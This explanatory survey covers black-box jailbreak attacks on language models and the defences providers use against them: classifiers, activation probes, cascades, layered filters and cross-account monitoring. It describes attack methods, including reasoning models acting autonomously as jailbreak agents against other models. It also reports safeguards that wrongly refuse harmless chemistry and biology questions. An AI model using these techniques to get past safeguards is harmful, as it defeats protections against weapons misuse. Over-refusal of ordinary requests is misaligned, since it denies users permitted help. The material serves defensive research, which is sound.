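Attackers who don't have a model's weights, and don't rely on a suffix transferred from another model, have to learn what works by querying the target. Each query may return token probabilities, a written reply, or only an indication that a safeguard classifier blocked the input. Each query also costs money and gives the provider another chance to detect the attack.

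### Searching with token probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion introduced a grey-box attack in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). It starts from a human-written prompt, randomly changes text added to that prompt, and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. The attack has the same goal as GCG but uses trial and error instead of the gradient.

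An attacker who can see token probabilities needs far fewer queries. If rewording a prompt raises the chance of a compliant opening to one in a thousand, a single query reveals the improvement. An attacker who sees only text would have to send the new prompt about a thousand times to expect one compliant reply.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tested this attack and 16 others on nine models, using 160 questions that violate providers' usage policies and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The probability-guided search succeeded on 87% of questions on average, including 74% on GPT-4 and 100% on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Four of the smaller models allow a comparison across levels of feedback:

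| Attack | Feedback from the target | Vicuna | ChatGLM3 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients | 87% | 44% | 56% | 51% |
| Probability-guided search | Token probabilities | 100% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| PAIR | Written replies | 76% | 54% | 48% | 46% |
| A popular hand-written prompt | None | 99% | 93% | 13% | 0% |

More feedback didn't reliably produce a better attack. GCG used the most information but did worse than the probability-guided search on all four models, probably in part because that search started from a prompt that a person had already designed to work. The hand-written prompt did very well on the two weaker models without any feedback.

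Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions with no attack. PAIR, described below, raised that rate by only seven percentage points, and the hand-written prompt lowered it. Chu and colleagues suspect that the developers of the Llama 3 models had trained them to reject well-known prompts of this kind.

The probability-guided search has a similar drawback, because it starts from a fixed prompt and its finished attacks all look alike. PromptGuard, a filter that detects jailbreak prompts, reduced the search's success rate to 0%.

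### Attacking models that read the replies

An attacker who sees only a model's text output can still learn from a refusal, which may include the reason for it. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) introduced PAIR, which uses a second language model to exploit such clues. The second model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score for how far the attack succeeded, and then uses both to improve the prompt. GCG needs far more attempts than PAIR, although these run on the attacker's own hardware.

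The resulting prompts are natural and varied, which makes them harder for a filter to detect. In tests by Chu and colleagues, PAIR and a related method called TAP still succeeded on more than 15% of requests when eight defences were running together.

PAIR sends the target each new prompt without the earlier ones. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026, *Nature Communications*) instead tests attacking models that hold a conversation with the target. The study used four reasoning models, which plan in notes that the target can't see. Each received one set of instructions and a harmful request to pursue, then talked to each of nine target models for ten turns without human help. Language models scored the replies for harm, with a maximum score of 5.

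The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 requests received the maximum score in at least one pairing of attacker and target. With 36 pairings, every request had 36 conversations in which to succeed. The results for individual models are more useful:

| Attacking model | Requests with a maximum score | Target model | Requests with a maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
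| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | o4-mini | 34% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Qwen3 235B failed mostly because it kept revealing its plan to the target model, or became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped once they had a harmful answer, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

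Two control experiments tested whether the conversations were responsible for the results. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant target gave a maximum-score answer to only about 4% of them, which rules out the possibility that the targets would have answered anyway. When the researchers used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker, only 4 of 900 replies received the maximum score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to the attack, but one non-reasoning model is weak evidence for that, and Qwen3 235B's results show that reasoning isn't enough by itself.

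The researchers warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models gets better at breaking the safeguards of other models. Hofer and colleagues found a similar pattern with prompt injections. The targets' own safeguards mattered at least as much here, since the same four attackers got maximum-score answers from DeepSeek-V3 on 63 of the 70 requests and from Claude 4 Sonnet on only two. It also helped to add a fixed instruction to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. With this instruction, only 5 of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 produced a maximum-score reply. The researchers left open how much it would reduce the model's usefulness to ordinary users.

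### One bit per query

The safeguard classifiers that protect the best-defended models give attackers the least feedback. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen both the user's messages and the model's answers. In a public challenge, people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break them, over more than 300,000 chats, and found one universal jailbreak.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described the first fully automated attack known to produce universal jailbreaks against this system. The main difficulty the attack overcame is that a strong classifier blocks nearly every early attempt, so the attacker can't tell whether a change has helped. The researchers withheld parts of the method, their code and the attack strings that worked on the commercial systems.

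They tested the attack in November 2025 on the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, with questions about biological misuse that the search had not used:

| Classifier | Average score without the attack | Average score with it | Best of 50 attempts | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 0% | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | $330 |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 0% | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | $210 |

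These scores measure how many of the technical details on a marking scheme appeared in the answers, so they are not attack success rates. The averages leave out empty replies. With some basic extra prompting, the average against Constitutional Classifiers rose to 68%. The table can't show which company had the better classifier, because the researchers used different questions for each company, designed around its policies.

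OpenAI had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans. On ordinary accounts, the repeated flags would probably have ended the search early. Developing the method took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. The attack bypassed only the classifier. A person found a separate jailbreak to get past the main model's refusals, although Davies and colleagues say such jailbreaks are much easier to find. Both companies have since developed countermeasures.

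An attacker has to do most of this work only once. The researchers found that a search on a single question could produce text that also worked on many others. Anyone who obtains that text can use it without repeating the 660,000 queries, so a provider has the best chance of catching the attack during the search.

### A model with weak safeguards

Some models can be jailbroken without any search. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The model refused every plain request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three simple attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of the requests in each area.

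The easiest of the three attacks took about 15 minutes and worked every time. It used a prompt that someone had posted on social media as a jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the prompt needed no changes to work on the new model. The other two attacks, which used a false claim of authority and a pre-filled start to the model's answer, took 45 and 150 minutes to develop and succeeded 99.6% of the time. None of the attacks required expertise in machine learning. The jailbroken model performed almost as well as usual on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

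A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have seen the model refuse all of them. Struppek and colleagues ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could at least have blocked a prompt that was already public. It cannot do this on copies of the model that people have downloaded.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

The old DeepSeek prompt is a universal jailbreak because the same text works for requests about many kinds of harm. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only a specific behaviour. Someone planning a complicated attack may need help with a dozen different steps, and might have to find a new narrow jailbreak for each.

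The boundary between the two is less settled. UK AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on a range of harmful questions other than those used to find it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. A jailbreak can meet that standard for cyberattacks and fail in every other domain.

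Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies jailbreaks by how harmful and how broad the unlocked behaviour is. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets only these requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

A draft severity scale from Anthropic rates a jailbreak by its breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating. Assessors can raise a narrow jailbreak's rating if it produces something severe, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

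### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic drafted the scale after a dispute over this question. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against this use.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told the US government on 11 June. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

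On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and working at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government's case rested partly on administration officials' view that the bypass opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If they were right, the safeguards meant to make Fable 5 fit for public release had failed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the company in a letter that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*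 (2026) reported. A White House official said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

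Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of discussion. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

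Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputes that the bypass was serious. It says the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrow ones, and it relied on monitoring to catch them. It argued that withdrawing models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

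A source close to the company also denied to Fox Business that the company had ever refused to fix anything. The source said officials first called to demand that the company take the model down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government then lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively and report malicious activity, and he reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

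Most of the public technical evidence suggests that the jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, gave Moussouris the report, and had a great deal to lose from a long shutdown. The government's evaluation may have included evidence that outsiders haven't seen.

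Even if everyone agreed that the jailbreak was narrow, they could still disagree about withdrawing the model. The first bypass found may be a sign of others, and on 12 June the government couldn't be sure how far this one extended. Waiting would have left a very capable model in public use. But every provider's safeguards have narrow gaps, so withdrawing models whenever someone finds a gap would leave few available. Such a policy could also discourage companies from being open with the government, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned in comments reported by Nolan. The decision depends largely on whether the provider can patch the gap before anyone exploits it, and on whether the government trusts the provider to try.

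### What black-box access costs the attacker

UK AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers cost only about one twentieth of a cent per query. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with a toolkit that automatically combines known techniques at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

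The $330 spent on breaking the classifiers covered only the queries, not the months of research beforehand, and the target was an older system, so the comparison doesn't show that Fable 5 is forty times harder to break. FAR.AI's estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and FAR.AI expects experts to find many more jailbreaks. $14,000 is a small sum for a government or a criminal group, so the price of queries mainly deters casual attackers.

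The targets differ more clearly in the time and skill needed to attack them. A beginner could jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 15 minutes with a prompt from social media, while an experienced researcher needed weeks to reproduce an attack on the best classifiers.

A black-box attacker has to make every attempt on the provider's servers, so the risk of detection rises with the number of queries. Suppose a provider closes an account after 100 blocked inputs, and its classifier blocks half of the 660,000 queries in a search. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, and the provider could look for similarities between them. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring for patterns across many queries. Such monitoring has far fewer queries to compare when an attacking model succeeds within a ten-turn conversation, and fewer still when the attacker copies someone else's jailbreak.

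## Defending a hosted model when it is used

Every query to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can run a safeguard classifier on every message, withhold token probabilities, limit how often each user sends queries, close accounts, and reserve its least restricted models for customers it has vetted. If it sells fine-tuning, it can also screen the training data. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without any of these defences.

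Providers can't rely on more capable models being harder to jailbreak. Davies reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement in some models to engineering work on safeguards.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented of these safeguards. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household products. Without the list of allowed topics, the classifiers would refuse far too many harmless questions.

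To turn the rules into training examples, Anthropic uses a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model writes requests that cover each category, then writes answers to them. Other software translates or rephrases these examples, or adds known jailbreak techniques to them. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add a large amount of harmless text to reduce false alarms, then fine-tune language models on the whole collection. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

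The finished system has two classifiers. The input classifier checks the whole prompt for harmful requests and for attempts to agree on a code that would disguise the answer. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. This lets honest users see text as soon as the model produces it, but the system can't take back anything it has already shown.

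Both classifiers help to block attacks. In a sample of attack prompts, about 14% succeeded against a model that had only its safety training. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and the two classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, also found that an openly available classifier that saw only the prompt missed more than a quarter of the prompts from one automated attack. Checking answers as well catches more, but the provider then pays to generate answers that it throws away.

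### What the 2025 tests measured

The usually quoted figures for the first Constitutional Classifiers come from two different versions. The first was a prototype built to be as robust as possible. Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team it, which means attacking a system so that its developer can find the weaknesses, and about 183 of them took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and probably closer to 4,700. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

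However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. It was not perfectly robust either, as nine reports got more than six questions answered at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues think that many of these exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that gained points through volume. One report seemed at first to have succeeded completely, but a software bug had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the output.

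The second version was much more practical. It covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations) and required 23.7% more computation than running the model alone. Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of its training data, and the success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. A similar version covering the prototype's full range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the small increase in refusals was partly due to the narrower rules.

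In this study, no one spent 3,000 hours attacking the version with the low refusal rate. Participants in the public challenge mentioned in the previous section found one universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers.

### Reading the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) presents the successor. The work started from two weaknesses in the older design. Some attackers got past the input classifier by breaking a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and scattering them through a longer text. Others had the model answer in disguised language, which the output classifier couldn't interpret because it wasn't given the question.

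Such tricks make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were concerned about this difference because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers scores even less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as it is generated, together with the conversation that led to it. A strange answer about cooking is easier to recognise as code when the classifier also has the instructions that set up the code. In new red teaming with eight questions, the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Red teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000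 on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model now had to read the answers.

### Why two stages cost less than one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of them. In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cheap one escalates a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

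$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Suppose the expensive classifier costs $1,000 per million exchanges. The dollar amounts in this example are invented, but the proportions are roughly those of Anthropic's system.

| Illustrative set-up | First stage | Second stage | Total per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive classifier reads everything | – | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| First stage costs a third as much and escalates 10% | $333 | $100 | $433 |
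| First stage is almost free and escalates 5.5% | about $0 | $55 | about $55 |

In the middle row, the first stage accounts for 77% of the total cost, so making that stage cheaper would save much more than escalating fewer exchanges.

The cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. If, hypothetically, the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the system stops about 93%. The second stage can't catch attacks that the first doesn't escalate, so the provider sets the first stage to flag exchanges readily. A false alarm there uses only a little computation, and the user never notices it. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, in which the first stage checks only whether a conversation touches on a sensitive topic such as biology.

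When Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade, people found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost exactly the same rate as with the exchange classifier alone. None of these attacks got all eight questions answered in enough detail. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks against the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Detectors that read internal activations

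For a first stage that costs almost nothing, the researchers used the model's activations, which it has already computed and which differ somewhat between harmful and harmless conversations. A linear probe is a very simple detector that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$z_t = u \cdot a_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

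Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and training determines the weights $u$ and the constant $b$. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than running it, because each example has a single label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to judge an answer that is still incomplete. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared paragraph, even though there is nothing wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the error at each token a weight of

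$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average score over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get very little weight, so there is almost no penalty for treating the shared paragraph as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a lot of weight and a large penalty. Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents one odd word from stopping an answer.

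In the final system, the probe runs on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The decision then gives 55% of the weight to the probe's score and 45% to the classifier's. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, this pairing worked better than two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
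|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier, the most computationally demanding of the four, needs about 40 times as much computation as the final system, and the older design needs about 29 times as much. Part of the saving comes from switching to a newer classifier, which cut computation by a factor of three, rather than from probes or cascades. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4, which is low enough that computation is no longer much of a reason to go without such a safeguard.

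The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, a system no better than the older design would still show one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between tests. The system is probably better than the older design, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it beats the plain cascade.

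Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its answers. That may be true for someone with only a chat window, who can't see the activations. But the adversarial suffixes discussed earlier worked partly by shifting activations away from refusal, so an attacker who can practise on a similar open model could still manipulate the hosted model's activations.

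### What a 0.05% refusal rate means in practice

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million exchanges. The 2025 prototype would have refused about 440,000 of those exchanges. The practical version that followed would have added about 3,800 refusals to those the model already made.

The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares figures from different set-ups. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own copy of the older design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so by that comparison the refusal rate fell by about a third. Anthropic's post also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries, including any harmful ones.

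Most of the 500 refusals are probably false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose ten of the million exchanges are attempts to get help with a weapon and the system catches all ten. The other 490 refusals are then mistakes, and a reviewer would read 49 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

A chemist may see these mistakes often, while someone who asks for recipes may never see one. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

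Safeguards that cover more subjects interrupt more people. The cybersecurity and biology filters on Claude Fable 5 switch the user to a weaker model when they detect a risky request. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early data, in which more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. The filters could still have affected up to one session in twenty, and the article describes them as "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating. Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Many of the affected questions had been ordinary, such as how to interpret lab results.

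A provider can also vary the safeguards by user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This arrangement spares some legitimate experts false alarms, but it makes the decision about whom to trust much more important.

### Why layers can fail together

Providers usually combine an input filter, a model trained to refuse and an output filter, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses. If each layer independently missed 10% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand would get through all three.

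That calculation holds for attacks that ignore how the system is built. If an attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt, they can work on each layer separately, and the effort of getting past the layers adds up instead of multiplying. For example, opening three combination locks with 100 settings each could take a million tries if the attacker learns only whether all three have opened, but at most 300 if they can tell which lock is still closed.

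McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues report in *STACK* that an attack aimed at each layer of defence in turn succeeded on 71% of requests about catastrophic harms, against a test system that had stopped every conventional attack they tried on the same requests. Their system used open models that were probably much smaller than commercial ones, so the figure doesn't predict how often the attack would succeed against Claude or ChatGPT. On the other hand, they let the system's filters block up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real service could tolerate.

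The attack depended on seeing which layer had blocked each attempt. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025) therefore recommends that providers make every refusal look the same and take the same amount of time, whichever layer produced it. It also recommends against using publicly available models as filters, since attackers can practise on them in private. Hiding the layers doesn't stop every attack, because attacks developed on one test system still succeeded 33% of the time on another that the attacker could not examine. To find out how well its own layers resist attack, a provider has to have them tested by someone who knows how they fit together.

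### Giving the attacker less to work with

Returning less information also makes automated attacks harder. Searches guided by token probabilities can't run on a service that returns only text. According to UK AISI, a classifier that reports only whether it blocked an input stops most earlier automated attacks, because they need scores, gradients or written feedback. Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded without these, but it took hundreds of thousands of queries.

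Rate limits slow down an attacker who needs that many queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, a search that needs 660,000 would take nearly two years on a single account. That also gives the provider plenty of time to notice the repeated blocks and close the account.

Monitoring across queries can also detect misuse in which no single question looks harmful. The person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT several separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions, then combine the answers using a weaker model that doesn't refuse. This isn't strictly a jailbreak, because the strong model answers only questions it wouldn't refuse anyway. On fifty multiple-choice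 questions about dangerous biology, GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. The best conventional jailbreak in the study raised this to 19%, and splitting up the questions raised it to 51%, though some of those answers would have been lucky guesses.

Brown and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A standard safeguard classifier scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the split-up questions. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

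Brown and colleagues then tried judging users instead of single prompts. They kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model read them together. Had they kept only the most recent prompts, an attacker could have pushed the incriminating ones out of view by asking plenty of harmless questions. With a larger model as the reader, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller one, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. To catch attackers who hid a few harmful queries among many harmless ones, the monitor had to flag many more innocent users.

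### Many accounts, and the cost to everyone else

All of this assumes that the provider knows which queries come from the same person. Attackers can open more accounts, and some groups already open thousands. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, but someone searching for a jailbreak could spread queries across accounts in the same way. The companies bought access through resellers that replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the queries meant for training with unrelated requests from other customers.

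A limit on each account does little against a network of that size, because no single account has to do anything unusual. The provider has to look for links between accounts. Anthropic says it found them in shared payment methods, coordinated timing, network addresses and other details of the requests. It has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts, shared technical clues with other AI companies, and tightened its checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that the resellers had exploited most. These measures make fake accounts more expensive and quicker to lose. However, a jailbreak search has to succeed only once, and the campaigns had already obtained millions of answers.

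Closer monitoring also affects people who have done nothing wrong. A provider must keep some of users' history to judge them by it, and the method that worked best for Brown and colleagues stores the most suspicious things each person has asked. For most people, these will be harmless questions about subjects such as medicines, crime or a novel they are writing. A mistaken ban also does more harm than a mistaken refusal, because it can cut someone off from a tool they need for work instead of denying them one answer. Identity checks make it harder for attackers to replace banned accounts, but they exclude honest users who can't prove who they are or have good reasons to stay anonymous, and they attach a real name to every question the provider keeps.

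## Testing a defence against the attacker it is meant to stop

A claim that a defence blocks 99% of jailbreaks means little unless the reader knows which jailbreaks were tested. Blocking 99% of the prompts on a public list is fairly easy, but it would be remarkable to block that share of attempts by someone who has studied the defence and has a week to attack it.

A threat model settles which attacks count. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that an attacker with a given goal, access, knowledge and budget could carry out, the number that matters is the success rate of the best one:

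$$\text{ASR}^{*}(\mathcal{A}) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{ASR}(a)$$

Without a threat model, the set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ is undefined, so there is no success rate to report. Testers can try only some of the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$, so the highest success rate they find is a lower limit on what a real attacker could achieve. Testing with only weak attacks makes any defence look good.

### Why old attacks overstate safety

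Many researchers test defences with collections of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. Developers have seen these collections and may have trained their models on them. Real attackers stop using jailbreaks that no longer work.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, which compares 19 attacks, shows that testing with an old list of attacks can mislead. Three well-known prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character worked on 95% to 100% of requests to Vicuna, an open model from 2023. On GPT-4o, all three scored 0%, while the same harmful requests scored 7% with no jailbreak. A tester who used only those three prompts would have recorded no successful attacks on GPT-4o, even though another attack in the comparison, which disguises the harmful request, worked on 98% of requests.

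Researchers made this mistake for years with image classifiers. Variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences. Training a classifier on a fixed set of distorted images didn't protect it against new distortions. Generating new attacks against the current classifier throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used. Nasr and colleagues think adaptive testing of language-model defences is worse now than testing of image classifiers was a decade ago.

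### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 recent defences. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

All the attacks repeat the same cycle: propose some candidate inputs, score the results, keep the promising ones and use them to write the next batch. They differ in how they produce the candidates:

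- The gradient attack is GCG, described earlier.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model with no safety training writes an input, sees the response and a score, and revises its attempt. Training then adjusts this model's weights so that it writes more of what scored well.
- In the search attack, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, drawing on a pool that the software keeps varied. It can query the target up to 800 times.
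- The human attack was an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers used only those of the four methods that they thought most likely to work. Ten of the 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injections and only two are meant to stop jailbreaks, so the headline result is mostly about prompt injection.

### The two jailbreak defences

RPO (robust prompt optimization) adds fixed text to the model's prompt. Its designers used a gradient search to find text that would make the model resist a collection of attacks generated in advance. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests from the HarmBench benchmark and GCG on 96%.

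RPO seems to fail even against attacks that don't adapt to it. In *CASCADE*, it lowered the success of five ready-made attacks by an average of only 2.2% and reduced the model's score for ordinary answers by 16.3%.

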